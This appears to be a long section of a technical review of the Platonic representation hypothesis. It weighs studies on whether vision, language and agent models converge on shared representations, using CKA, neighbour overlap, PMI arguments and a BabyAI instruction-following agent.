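Huh and colleagues propose three hypotheses for why models would converge on a common representation. The multitask scaling hypothesis is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few tasks, so training on more tasks leaves less room for models to differ. The capacity hypothesis is that larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. The simplicity bias hypothesis is that deep networks are biased toward simple solutions, and larger networks more strongly so.

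The argument from tasks has a gap, because a set of solutions can shrink without its members becoming more alike. If a linear layer with weights $W$ reads a representation $X$, then multiplying $X$ by any invertible matrix $A$ leaves performance on every task unchanged once the layer compensates, because $(XA)(A^{-1}W) = XW$. Adding more tasks of this sort never removes that freedom. Lu and colleagues cite a proof that, for a broad class of models, what a model computes determines its representation up to a linear map. This limits how much representations can differ, but a linear map can still change every input's nearest neighbour.

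Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, ran the missing experiments on whether networks become more similar when they share tasks or training data. They made images that each contained a coloured shape and a digit, then trained pairs of networks on the same images while varying how much their tasks overlapped. At the lowest level of overlap, one network learned shapes and the other digits. At the middle level, each learned two attributes, one of which they shared. At the highest, both learned colour, shape and digit. Similarity rose with the overlap in tasks. It also rose when the researchers kept the task fixed and had the two networks share more of their training examples, and it was highest when both kinds of overlap increased together.

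This supports the idea that shared tasks make networks alike. But the multitask hypothesis is about the *number* of tasks, and in this design the number rises with the overlap, from one attribute to three. Separating the two effects would require training two networks on many tasks with none in common. Shared training examples could also explain convergence without any of the three hypotheses, because large language models learn from overlapping scrapes of the web. This explanation applies less directly to a text model and an image model, which have no training examples in common in the ordinary sense.

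The evidence on capacity is mixed. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review of how well language models match brain activity, describes a comparison of trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width. After controlling for width, the researchers found that larger models no longer matched the brain better, and the improvement from training may even have shrunk with size. The result bears on the hypothesis only indirectly, because it concerns brains rather than vision models, but it shows that an effect of size can easily be mistaken for convergence.

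Capacity alone is also not enough in principle to explain convergence. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes the capacity hypothesis as the idea that larger models can behave in more ways, so two architectures are more likely to share some behaviour. But larger models also have more ways to differ. Huh and colleagues recognise this and ask what would stop a billion-parameter model from learning something needlessly complicated. Their answer is simplicity bias, so the capacity hypothesis depends on it.

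Simplicity bias has had the least direct testing in cross-modal comparisons, but Shi and colleagues calculate its effect exactly in a small model. The model is a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input with one linear layer and reconstructs it with another. Under idealised gradient descent, the random starting weights help determine the final distances, so the CKA between two runs stays below 1 however much data they get. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, makes the distances the same across runs, so in this case a preference for simple solutions produces a match that more data cannot. However, real networks outside the theorem's assumptions contradicted several of its predictions, and the theorem only compares runs of one design on one kind of data.

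### The argument from co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for what the common endpoint could be. They assume an idealised world made up of a sequence of discrete events $z$. A camera records each event as an image $x$, and a writer records it as a text $y$. The image and the text are each a one-to-one function of the event, so different events always give different images and different texts.

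A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and has to tell those that occurred close together in time from those drawn independently. Let $P(x_a, x_b)$ be the probability that two observations occur together, and let a share $p$ of the training pairs be genuine. The odds that a given pair is genuine are then

$$\frac{p\,P(x_a, x_b)}{(1-p)\,P(x_a)P(x_b)}.$$

The learner represents the logarithm of these odds as an inner product of two vectors. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training therefore ends at

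$$\langle f_X(x_a), f_X(x_b)\rangle = \underbrace{\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)P(x_b)}}_{K_{\mathrm{PMI}}(x_a,x_b)} + c_X,$$

where $c_X$ is a constant. $K_{\mathrm{PMI}}$ is the pointwise mutual information (PMI). It is positive for observations that occur together more often than chance would have it and negative for those that do so less often.

Now the one-to-one assumption does its work. If each event has its own image, two images occur together exactly as often as the two events do, and the same holds for texts. So

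$$\langle f_X(x_a), f_X(x_b)\rangle - c_X = K_{\mathrm{PMI}}(z_a, z_b) = \langle f_Y(y_a), f_Y(y_b)\rangle - c_Y.$$

Both learners arrive at the same similarity matrix up to a constant. The constant doesn't affect distances, and centering removes it, so the CKA between the two learners would be exactly 1.

The step from images and texts back to events fails when captions omit what images show. In an invented example, the world has four equally likely events: a car by day, a car by night, a bird by day and a bird by night. Successive events share the time of day with probability 0.8 and, independently, the kind of object with probability 0.6. The images show both the object and the time of day, but each caption is only the word "car" or "bird".

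| Compared with "car by day" | PMI from images | PMI from captions |
|---|---|---|
| Car by day | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Bird by day | 0.25 | −0.22 |
| Car by night | −0.73 | 0.18 |
| Bird by night | −1.14 | −0.22 |

The image learner places the car by day nearest to the bird by day, while the text learner places it nearest to the car by night, which has the same caption. The nearest neighbours of the other three events also differ between the learners, so the neighbour overlap at $k=1$ is 0, and CKA is 0.28. Both learners have learned their data perfectly, and scaling them up further would not bring them closer. If the captions also included the time of day, CKA would be 1.

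Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument strictly holds only for one-to-one observations. They suggest that in other cases, the amount of information shared by images and captions limits how closely the models can align, which fits their result with longer captions. The maximum possible alignment for ordinary captions is unknown, so a score of 0.16 could be close to it or far below it.

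Another gap is that a table of PMI values can be a table of inner products only if it meets a mathematical condition (positive semi-definiteness, after adding a constant). Huh and colleagues prove that the table meets it if the world is smooth enough, but their sufficient condition is severe. With a thousand equally likely events, the PMI values of all pairs of different events would have to lie within about 0.01 of each other, unless some pairs almost never co-occur. They call the condition "somewhat strict" and expect that it can be relaxed, since convergence doesn't need an exact fit.

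Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, raise further objections. Co-occurrence in a text corpus may differ from co-occurrence in an image collection. Real representations have at most a few thousand dimensions, while the PMI table would cover billions of items, and Bangachev et al. know of no evidence that so few dimensions could capture the table. Models such as CLIP also learn a temperature, a scaling factor in the objective, and the best solution then no longer follows PMI.

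The most damaging objection concerns generality. The proof covers contrastive learners, but the language models in the main experiment predict the next token.

Huh and colleagues reply that other researchers have made similar arguments for predictive models, and they add a small check with colours. But the proof does not cover the models they compared.

### Same neighbours, different geometry

Even two contrastive learners need not end up with the same similarity matrix. In the simplified setting where Shi and colleagues found that two objectives lead to the same order of distances, they also derive how the distances differ. If one learner places two inputs at a squared distance $D$, the other places them at

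$$g_t(D) = 2\left(1 - e^{-D/(2t)}\right),$$

where $t$ is the temperature. With $t = 0.5$, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73, so the second is now only 1.4 times the first instead of twice. This is a monotone stretching, so every input keeps its neighbours, but CKA stays below 1 even with unlimited data.

This theorem weakens the Platonic argument but preserves part of it. Learners with different objectives can't be expected to share a similarity matrix, but they could share an order of distances, which would be enough for their neighbours to overlap. This might explain why Huh and colleagues saw a clearer trend with neighbours than with CKA. The explanation is tentative, because real image networks trained with the two objectives did not even keep the same neighbours.

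Bangachev and colleagues start from attributes instead of co-occurrence. On their account, a photograph of a dog on a beach activates a few attributes out of a very large number, such as "dog", "sand" and "sea", and a network adds up one direction for each. They write the representation of an input $X$ as

$$f(X) = A\,\big(Z(X) \odot M(X)\big) + \eta.$$

$Z(X)$ is a list of zeros and ones that marks which attributes apply, and is the same for every network. $M(X)$ lists the strength of each attribute, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of $A$ are the network's directions for the attributes, and $\eta$ is noise from limited training data. Two inputs that share many attributes will be close in any network whose directions are nearly perpendicular and whose noise is low. Their exact distance depends on the strengths, which vary between networks, so the model also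 predicts shared neighbours without a shared geometry.

They tested each part on 30 sets of representations from text, image and joint models. To extract attributes, they used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a combination of a few directions from a learned set of 16,384. The sparse vectors usually had higher neighbour overlap than the original ones, especially between modalities. Subtracting each model's average vector also raised the overlap for all pairs. To test the noise, they compared language models with text embedding models on common English words. Alignment was lower for rarer words, and the drop was proportional to one over the square root of the word's frequency, which is also how sampling error grows as examples become scarcer.

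The word experiment is the cleanest of these, but it compares text with text. In the sparse experiment, the researchers dropped attributes that were active on more than 10% of the inputs, and this filtering may have contributed to the gain. The theory also assumes that a picture and its caption activate the same attributes, which is what most needs explaining. It doesn't explain why a network that has only processed pixels should pick out the attributes that English has words for.

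### Did people put the structure there?

Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues argue that vision and language models learn from independent data, so "the only common source of bias is the world". By this argument, any similarity between them must arise because both model the world.

But people are another common source of the data. They decide what to photograph, put the main object in the middle and choose which pictures to keep. They also write the text, and tend to write about the things they photograph. A vision model and a language model could have similar representations because both have learned how people categorize the world and what they pay attention to.

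This affects how to interpret several of the results above. In the study by Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, the vision model with the highest score had learned from class labels, which are words. It reached 64%, while a model that had learned without labels reached around 55% with the same language model. Class labels also more than doubled BEIT's caption score. Maniparambil and colleagues found that a curated image collection gave better alignment with language than an uncurated one of the same size, particularly for smaller models. Curation may simply remove bad pictures, but it also brings human judgement into the data.

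Training without labels doesn't remove this influence, because the label-free model learned from ImageNet, whose images people had collected class by class. The influence is also present in the test data, because a person either wrote each caption while looking at the picture or chose the picture to go with the text. LLaMA may also have been trained on some of the captions in the main experiment, since its training data include Wikipedia.

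This explanation doesn't exclude the Platonic one. People distinguish dogs from cars because dogs and cars differ, so human habits partly reflect how the world is. The two explanations make different predictions about structure in the world that people rarely notice or name. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, a vision model trained on footage that nobody framed or selected, such as recordings from a camera fixed to an animal, should still align with language models as it improves. If people supplied the shared structure, the model's alignment should stay well below that of a model trained on the same number of photographs from the web.

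## Does the vision-language result survive larger datasets, newer models and chance baselines?

In 2024, the case for convergence between vision and language rested on the finding that language models that predicted text better shared more of their ten nearest neighbours with a vision model. Huh and colleagues measured this on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, without correcting for chance. In 2026, several groups repeated the experiment with a different baseline, more images, newer language models or better captions. Most kept the original images or models, so their results are easy to compare.

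### Correcting the trend for chance

Gröger and colleagues paired 12 language models with 17 vision models, 204 pairs in all. For each pair, they took the highest score over all combinations of layers, as in the original experiment, and calibrated it by shuffling the captions. Before calibration, the correlation between the scores and the language models' capability was 0.86 for linear CKA and 0.89 for Procrustes distance. Calibration reduced these correlations to 0.45 and 0.39, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85.

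Gröger and colleagues concluded that the apparent convergence in CKA came mostly from the width and depth of the larger models. They replaced the Platonic hypothesis with a weaker one, named after Plato's student Aristotle, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other. They saw little evidence that networks also converge on the overall geometry. They call the new hypothesis a refinement because networks with the same geometry would also have the same neighbours.

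Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration itself could have removed the CKA trend. A calibrated maximum compares the best layer's score with a threshold that a different layer may have set. Suppose the best layer of a small language model scores 0.50 against a vision model, the best layer of a larger one scores 0.55, and both layers have a chance level of 0.10. Calibrated against their own chance levels, the scores are 0.44 and 0.50, so alignment rises with size. Now suppose the larger model also has a layer with a chance level of 0.30. The threshold, which is based on the highest score on shuffled data, rises to about 0.30, and the larger model's calibrated score drops to 0.36. Alignment then seems to fall with size, even though the larger model's best layer is still better aligned than the smaller model's.

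Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem because its chance level, unlike that of CKA, is the same for every layer. Shi and colleagues tested the idea on four families of language models. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and model size, averaged over the vision models:

| Language models | CKA trend before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
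| LLaMA | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold followed the highest chance level of any layer pair. For three of them, the researchers had predicted the thresholds from single-model activations before computing any cross-modal score for the new models. Only Pythia kept its trend, because its CKA grew by 0.024 with each doubling of model size while its threshold grew by only 0.006. In the other families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as CKA.

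When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration no longer changed the direction of the trend in any family. This supports their explanation. But when they calibrated each layer pair separately for LLaMA before taking the maximum, the trend still reversed, to −0.88, contrary to their prediction. The LLaMA and OpenLLaMA families also had only three sizes each, and three models fall in any given order by chance one time in six.

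The loss of the CKA trend is therefore weak evidence against global convergence, but these results don't support global convergence either. The neighbour trend can also depend on how extreme activations are handled. Without the cut-off that Huh and colleagues used, the trend in neighbour overlap at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models reversed from 0.84 to −0.92, and the CKA trend also reversed.

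### Do the models share only their neighbours?

Neighbour overlap, unlike CKA, is local and ignores distances, as You and colleagues point out. To find out which difference matters, they used the overlap of minimum spanning trees, which is global but ignores distances. On the same 204 pairs, calibrated tree overlap also rose with model capability. They concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to global structure.

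Across the 204 pairs, however, tree overlap and neighbour overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968, which suggests that they measure nearly the same thing. Shi and colleagues found that links from an input to its nearest neighbour, which every spanning tree contains, made up about 88% of the links shared by a vision model's tree and a language model's tree. Only the remaining links, which join one cluster of neighbours to another, can provide evidence of global structure. At the last layer, all 136 pairs of models in this test shared more of these links than expected by chance, and at the middle layer 93% did. The models therefore show some global agreement, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number of shared links grows with model size.

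You and colleagues also tested whether models that share a neighbour agree on how far away it is. They gave each shared neighbour the weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_X - \log d_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the two models' distances, each divided by a typical large distance in its own model, and $\tau$ sets the tolerance. With $\tau = 0.1$, a 10% mismatch reduces the weight to 0.39, and with $\tau = 0.01$ to less than 0.0001. As they lowered $\tau$ from 1 to 0.1 and 0.01, the score retained 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value.

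A stricter test inevitably lowers the score, so the drop means little in itself. By a rough calculation, we would expect these three percentages if the two models' distances to a shared neighbour differed by 15% to 20% on average. This is a moderate disagreement, and few people would expect separately trained networks to match as precisely as the strictest settings require. The rank correlation between alignment and capability also weakened as the tolerance shrank, which is more informative because shrinking all scores by the same factor would not have changed it.

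Vision and language models disagree about the order of distances. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting curves that predict one model's distances from the other's. A monotone curve can correct for models stretching the distances differently, but not for ordering them differently. After a straight-line fit, allowing any monotone curve explained only about 0.1% or less of the mismatch in the median pair, so almost all of the remaining mismatch is disagreement about order.

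### Why ten neighbours among a thousand is a coarse test

The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs are the closest 1%, and in such a small and varied collection they may not be very similar to the input. If the collection contains only a handful of cars, those cars will be among a car's nearest neighbours in both a vision model and a language model, even if the two models represent make, colour or pose differently.

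An invented example shows how much the overlap can depend on the size of the collection when $k$ is fixed. Two networks represent 1,100 captioned pictures, 11 on each of 100 topics. They agree on the topics, but each arranges the items within a topic at random. Every item has exactly ten companions on its topic, so the overlap at $k=10$ is 1. If the collection grows to 1.1 million items on the same 100 topics, an item's ten nearest neighbours in each network are a random draw from 10,999 companions. The expected overlap drops to about 0.0009, although the networks are the same. Setting $k$ to 1% of the collection brings it back to almost 1, although the networks still agree on nothing finer than the topic.

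In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues ran this test on real models. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia images as queries and looked for their neighbours in increasingly large collections, up to 15 million captioned images from the web. The overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at $k=10$ and from 0.058 to 0.001 at $k=1$. The overlap remained stable when $k$ was set to 1% of the collection.

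Each model found much closer neighbours when the collection grew from the original 1,024 items to a million. The cosine similarity between an image and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 for DINOv2, and the equivalent figure for OpenLLaMA rose from 0.50 to 0.76. But the two models usually found different neighbours. For a picture of a car, for example, the vision model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car in any pose.

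An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level for ten neighbours among 15 million. Koepke and colleagues argue that a high multiple of chance doesn't show convergence, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail. Many of the surviving matches were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as slightly different crops of the same photograph.

Overlap still fell as the collection grew when the researchers used larger models or models from other families, and when they chose the best layers anew for each collection size. Poor captions were not the main cause of the drop. When a Gemini model rewrote the captions for a million images as descriptions of about 500 words, the scores were higher but still fell with collection size.

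### Is the collapse only an effect of scale?

Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at least partly to the change of scale, since a fixed $k$ tests finer distinctions in a larger collection. If so, scores for small and large collections measure different things, and a lower score doesn't contradict the original result. In their test on COCO photographs, scores at $k=10$ and $k=100$ were within 4% of each other when $k$ was the same share of the collection.

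But this explanation alone does not account for how much the overlap falls. Two models that agreed on both fine and coarse distinctions would keep their overlap as the collection grew, and models of the same modality come much closer to this than the cross-modal pair does. In the experiments by Koepke and colleagues, two sizes of OpenLLaMA kept an overlap between 0.59 and 0.62 at $k=1$, and two sizes of DINOv2 between 0.35 and 0.45. No same-modality pair lost more than about half of its overlap, while the cross-modal pair's overlap at $k=1$ shrank by a factor of about 50.

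Two sizes of the same model are likely to overlap a lot, because they share their design and most or all of their training data. Koepke and colleagues also compared DINOv2 with CLIP's image encoder, which was trained very differently. These two models overlapped less than the two DINOv2 models did, but their overlap was still much more stable than the cross-modal overlap.

The COCO measurements by Shi and colleagues give a finer comparison. As the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 photographs, the median overlap at $k=10$ between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Their fitted slopes translate into the following loss for each doubling of the collection:

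| Models compared | Overlap lost per doubling |
|---|---|
| Two Pythia models with different random starting weights | less than 1% |
| Two vision models | 14% |
| A vision model and a language model | 33% |
| Unrelated models | 50% |

Vision-language pairs therefore fall between pairs of vision models and pairs of unrelated models. Even two vision models lose more than half of their overlap over this range, so some loss is normal for models with different training. Scale explains why the scores fall, and the difference between the slopes shows that vision and language models differ more in the fine distinctions they make than models of the same modality do. The two papers are compatible on this point, though their emphasis differs.

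### When one picture has many captions

An image can have many correct captions, and the same short caption can fit many images. The original experiment avoided this by using one caption per image. Koepke and colleagues instead used a dataset with 12 generated images for each caption. As they added the images, overlap at $k=10$ fell from 0.119 to 0.012. In the opposite test, with 11 generated captions for each image, it fell from 0.110 to 0.008.

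We can learn little about the models from this drop. When a collection contains 12 pictures of the same scene, each picture's nearest neighbours in the vision model will naturally be the other 11. The language model has only one caption for all 12, so its neighbours must come from other scenes. The overlap falls sharply even if both models represent the scenes in the same way.

CKA and RSA scores on the same activations confirm this. With more images per caption, CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66, and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59. With more captions per image, both were lower but equally stable. Koepke and colleagues therefore treat the drop as a limitation of the measure. The drop still matters for how far the 2024 result generalises, because ordinary collections rarely match images and captions one-to-one. In their Wikipedia data, about a quarter of the images had more than one caption before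 they removed duplicates.

### How close do the scores come to the same-modality ceiling?

A cross-modal score is easier to interpret next to the score that two good models of the same modality reach on the same inputs. Koepke and colleagues made this comparison on photographs from ImageNet, with captions that a Gemini model had written at several lengths. They compared 12 language models with DINOv2 and calibrated all the scores:

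| What the measure compares | Cross-modal score as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA, all images | 83–92% |
| RSA, all images | 51–58% |
| RSA, images within the same class | 77–85% |
| RSA, averages of whole classes | about 84% (0.79 against 0.94 for the weakest vision pair) |

CKA comes close to the ceiling because it gives most weight to the few directions with the highest variance. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the top three directions of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, RSA between the two models was 0.75. These directions accounted for about 30% of each model's variance but 80% of the weight in CKA. Adding the remaining directions lowered RSA to 0.55 but hardly changed CKA.

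Koepke and colleagues argue that the lower-variance directions contain more than noise. The stronger evidence is that adding these directions lowered RSA by at most 0.02 between two vision models or two language models, so models of one modality share structure in these directions that models of the other modality don't. They also argue that each model's agreement with its own complete representation keeps rising as they add directions, but this would happen with noise too, because the partial representation gets closer to the complete one either way.

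In their results, agreement within classes, measured against the ceiling, is much higher than agreement over all images. This fits poorly with their summary of agreement on coarse categories and disagreement on the fine structure within them. In a sample with 15 images from each of many classes, fewer than 1% of all pairs come from the same class. The low RSA over all images therefore almost entirely reflects disagreements about pairs from different classes, such as whether a particular dog is closer to a particular teapot or to a particular truck. Huh and colleagues switched to comparing nearest neighbours in 2024 because they suspected that such comparisons don't matter. Whether the gap of 42 to 49 percentage points is important depends on whether they are right.

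The ceiling also depends on the models that define it. The RSA between two DINOv2 models was about 0.95, but between DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 it was about 0.82. A cross-modal score of 0.55 is 58% of the first ceiling and 67% of the second.

Longer captions closed part of the gap, in line with what Huh and colleagues had found, but the gain stopped at 100 to 250 words and the cross-modal scores stayed below the ceiling. On the original Wikipedia images, too, RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82 as the generated descriptions became longer. The original captions gave lower scores than generated ones of any length, and even language models from different families were less aligned on them. The captions therefore caused part of the low alignment reported in 2024.

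*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison with models that learned from images and text together. On COCO and on DOCCI, a dataset with long human-written captions, vision models trained without text shared more than 30% of their ten nearest neighbours with language models specialised in text embedding. This was more than the image and text encoders of CLIP, or of SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type, shared with each other. Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a recent joint model that does very well at finding images from text, scored higher than all of these. Pairs of models from the same modality reached about 50%.

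Exceeding CLIP is less impressive than it sounds, because CLIP's training compares images with captions but never directly compares two images or two captions. CLIP can therefore match images with captions well even if the images don't have the same neighbours as their captions. The comparison does show that 0.3 is not low by the standards of models that people already use to connect images and text. The same-modality figure is more relevant to convergence, and the gap to it remains large.

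Herbst and colleagues also found that about 100 principal directions, out of 1,536 to 5,120 in the language models, preserved the overlap in neighbours on the Wikipedia images, but very strong compression destroyed it. The overlap therefore needs far more than the three directions at which RSA peaked on ImageNet, and the shared structure, though coarse, is richer than a division into animals, vehicles and buildings.

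In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) tested the shared structure by using it to match images to captions without any known pairs, relying only on the geometry within each model. Earlier work on matching without known pairs had been limited to small datasets or to averages over whole classes. According to Shi and colleagues, the method ranked an average of 15% of the candidates ahead of the correct COCO partner, compared with 50% for guessing and 0.06% for CLIP. Debiased CKA predicted the success of the matching better than neighbour overlap did, which suggests that the global geometry contains usable information. The method can also fail when the structure is there. For recordings of two people reading the same sentences, processed by one speech encoder, a perfect match existed, but the method still ranked about 27% of the candidates ahead of the correct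 one.

### Do better language models still align better?

The 2024 trend predicts that newer and stronger language models should align even better with vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested this on 55 language models with the original images and $k=10$. They fitted a straight line to the benchmark scores and alignment of the 19 models from the original study, then used it to predict the alignment $a_i$ of 36 recent ones. They scored the predictions $\hat a_i$ with

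$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}.$$

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means the line predicts recent models' alignment less accurately than using their average, $\bar a$, for every model.

| Benchmark | $R^2$, original models | $R^2$, recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
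| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The trend continues to some extent for the two benchmarks closest to text prediction, but not for the other four. Many recent models were further trained to follow instructions or reason, which might explain the change by moving their representations away from those of vision models, but recent models without such training didn't follow the earlier trend either. When similarity was measured with calibrated CKA or RSA instead of neighbour overlap, the prediction failed on all six benchmarks.

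A negative $R^2$ shows that the old line no longer fits, but it doesn't show that the trend has ended. If alignment kept rising with capability but only half as steeply, the correlation among recent models could be perfect while $R^2$ was negative. Koepke and colleagues see signs that alignment is saturating, not just rising more slowly, because smoothed curves through all 55 models flatten at the upper end for CKA and RSA. However, they varied the vision model only among four sizes of DINOv2, so the vision models could also be limiting alignment.

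Herbst and colleagues found that the captions make a large difference. They measured the overlap between DINOv3 and each of 21 language models, old and recent, and correlated it with the language models' MMLU scores. The correlation was 0.46 on the Wikipedia images and 0.66 on DOCCI, with or without calibration. On CC3M, which has short machine-written captions, it was 0.26 and could easily have arisen by chance. The correlation seems to depend mainly on whether the captions accurately describe what is visible, which many Wikipedia captions don't. Length seems to matter less, because the correlation on DOCCI was still 0.59 after a language model had shortened the captions to a tenth of their length.

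This result reopens the question but doesn't fully answer the objection. The 21 models range from the older BLOOMZ to recent Qwen and Gemma models, so a positive correlation could come from the difference between weak and strong models even if alignment has levelled off among the strongest. The models also come from a few families, so they are not 21 independent observations. The test again used the ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 images. On the Wikipedia images, Koepke and colleagues found that the capability trend disappeared at $k=10$ once the collection grew to a million, but returned when they set $k$ to 1% of the collection. Better language models may therefore match vision models more closely in the broad arrangement of their representations, but not in the details.

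The correlation also depends on the type of capability. On DOCCI, alignment correlated even more strongly with ARC scores, at 0.73, but not significantly with scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Herbst and colleagues suggest that MMLU and ARC draw on knowledge about the world that images also reflect, while arithmetic does not. Huh and colleagues had treated the link between alignment and school mathematics as evidence for their hypothesis. The newer result makes it more likely that the link arose because the better models in their sample were better in general.

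### Video and sound

The results for video resemble those for images. Gröger et al. compared language models with four sizes of the video encoder VideoMAE. Calibrated CKA showed no trend. Neighbour overlap rose with the capability of the language model, but the rise was clear only for the two larger encoders. The smaller ones seem to be too weak for a better language model to make a difference. The encoders had received extra training on labelled videos of human actions, which might have supplied word-like categories, but versions without this training showed the same trend. You et al. tested 143 pairs of visual encoders and language models on video, and all exceeded chance in both neighbour and tree overlap. The trend again weakened when the measure required stricter agreement on distances.

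Koepke and colleagues extended their test of collection size to 100,000 videos and, separately, to 100,000 sound recordings. As each collection grew, overlap fell when the number of neighbours was fixed but stayed stable when that number was 1% of the collection. Better language models aligned slightly better with the video encoder but no better with the audio encoder. The sound recordings' short captions may explain the lack of improvement with audio, since short captions also limited alignment for images. These results are preliminary because the tests used only one video encoder and one audio encoder.

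### How much convergence do the results allow?

Together, the studies leave no serious doubt that separately trained vision and language models share structure. This structure remains after every correction for chance, and it is detailed, involving about a hundred dimensions. Claims that only local neighbourhoods converge go too far, because the "local" test covers the closest 1% of a small collection and the case against a global trend depends partly on the researchers' calibration.

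The evidence that alignment grows with capability is good for broad similarities, informative captions and tests of factual knowledge, missing for finer similarities, and mixed for the strongest recent models. A common endpoint would require cross-modal alignment to approach the same-modality ceiling, and nobody has shown that it does. Longer captions and larger models have so far not closed the gap, but this doesn't rule out a common endpoint, since today's models could still be far from it.

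A more decisive experiment would measure overlap at $k=10$ between increasingly strong language and vision models, using a million images with accurate, detailed captions. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that this overlap will rise toward the level found between two independently trained vision models. If models share only a broad arrangement of the world, overlap at $k=10$ should stay near its present level while overlap with $k$ set to 1% of the collection continues to grow.

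## Does an agent trained to act organise instructions as language models do?

Vision and language models both learn from what people chose to photograph or write about, whereas an agent that learns to act only needs representations that lead to the right actions. Milano and Nolfi tested whether such an agent organises instructions the way pretrained models do. They found far more overlap than chance would produce. However, two models could get the same scores if they shared only a rough grouping of the instructions.

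### How the agent learned its instructions

The agent acts in BabyAI, a grid world of coloured objects that Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) introduced to study how many examples a network needs to learn instructions. The agent sees only the cells in front of it and learns from demonstrations by a program called the bot.

Milano and Nolfi used three tasks: approaching an object ("go to", "move towards"), fetching one ("pick up") and keeping away from one ("escape from", "stay away", "avoid"). The original BabyAI language had no command for keeping away. Combining the six action phrases with three objects (box, key, ball) and six colours gives 108 instructions, such as "escape from the blue box".

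The bot supplied 10,000 demonstrations, or about 93 per instruction. Each one records the instruction $L$ and, for every step, the image $O$ of the agent's surroundings and the bot's move $a$. Behavioural cloning trains the network to give the bot's moves a high probability, by minimising

$$-\sum_{\text{episodes } i}\ \sum_{\text{steps } j} \log p(a_{ij} \mid O_{ij}, L_i).$$

The network has a branch for text and a branch for images. The text branch gives each word a vector of 100 numbers, passes these vectors through a small transformer and condenses the result into one vector of 128 numbers, the action embedding. Another part of the network uses this embedding to pick out what matters in the image, then chooses among six moves: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and open. The action embedding depends only on the words, so an instruction has the same embedding in every room.

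The text branch was not trained on a text corpus, which makes this a cleaner test than one with a pretrained language encoder. But two of the image branch's layers came from a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, so human categories had some influence on what the agent could perceive.

Milano and Nolfi trained ten agents from different random starting weights. The agents succeeded in up to 95% of the escape tasks and 85% of the others, whichever synonym the instruction used. These are decent results for so few demonstrations. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues needed roughly 150,000 to 190,000 demonstrations to succeed 99% of the time in a similar task, where the agent must reach a named object among distractors, although they used a different network.

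Milano and Nolfi trained their agent on a fixed record of the bot's moves, and it acted for itself only during testing. The training therefore doesn't fit their description of an agent that shapes its own experience through its actions, in contrast to language models that passively absorb text. The experiment compares learning to predict words with learning to predict moves, and provides little evidence about learning by trial and error.

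### What the comparison found

After training the agent, Milano and Nolfi gave the same 108 sentences to its text branch and to six pretrained models: BERT, CLIP, BLIP and three language models that predict the next word (Qwen, LLaMA and DeepSeek). Like CLIP, BLIP learned from captioned images, but it also learned by writing captions. For each model, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between every pair of sentences. They then measured precision-at-$k$, which here is the same as neighbour overlap, and Procrustes distance, but not CKA.

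These are the average overlaps between the ten agents and each model:

| Compared with the agent | $k=1$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ | $k=15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| LLaMA | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| BLIP | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| BERT | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| CLIP | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Random vectors | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

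At $k=15$, the three next-word models and BLIP share about two thirds of their neighbours with the agent, while the next-word models share 83% to 93% with each other. To check whether chance could explain the overlap, Milano and Nolfi shuffled the sentences of one model 1,000 times and recomputed the overlap at $k=15$. Every pair of real models overlapped significantly more than its shuffled versions (p < 0.001).

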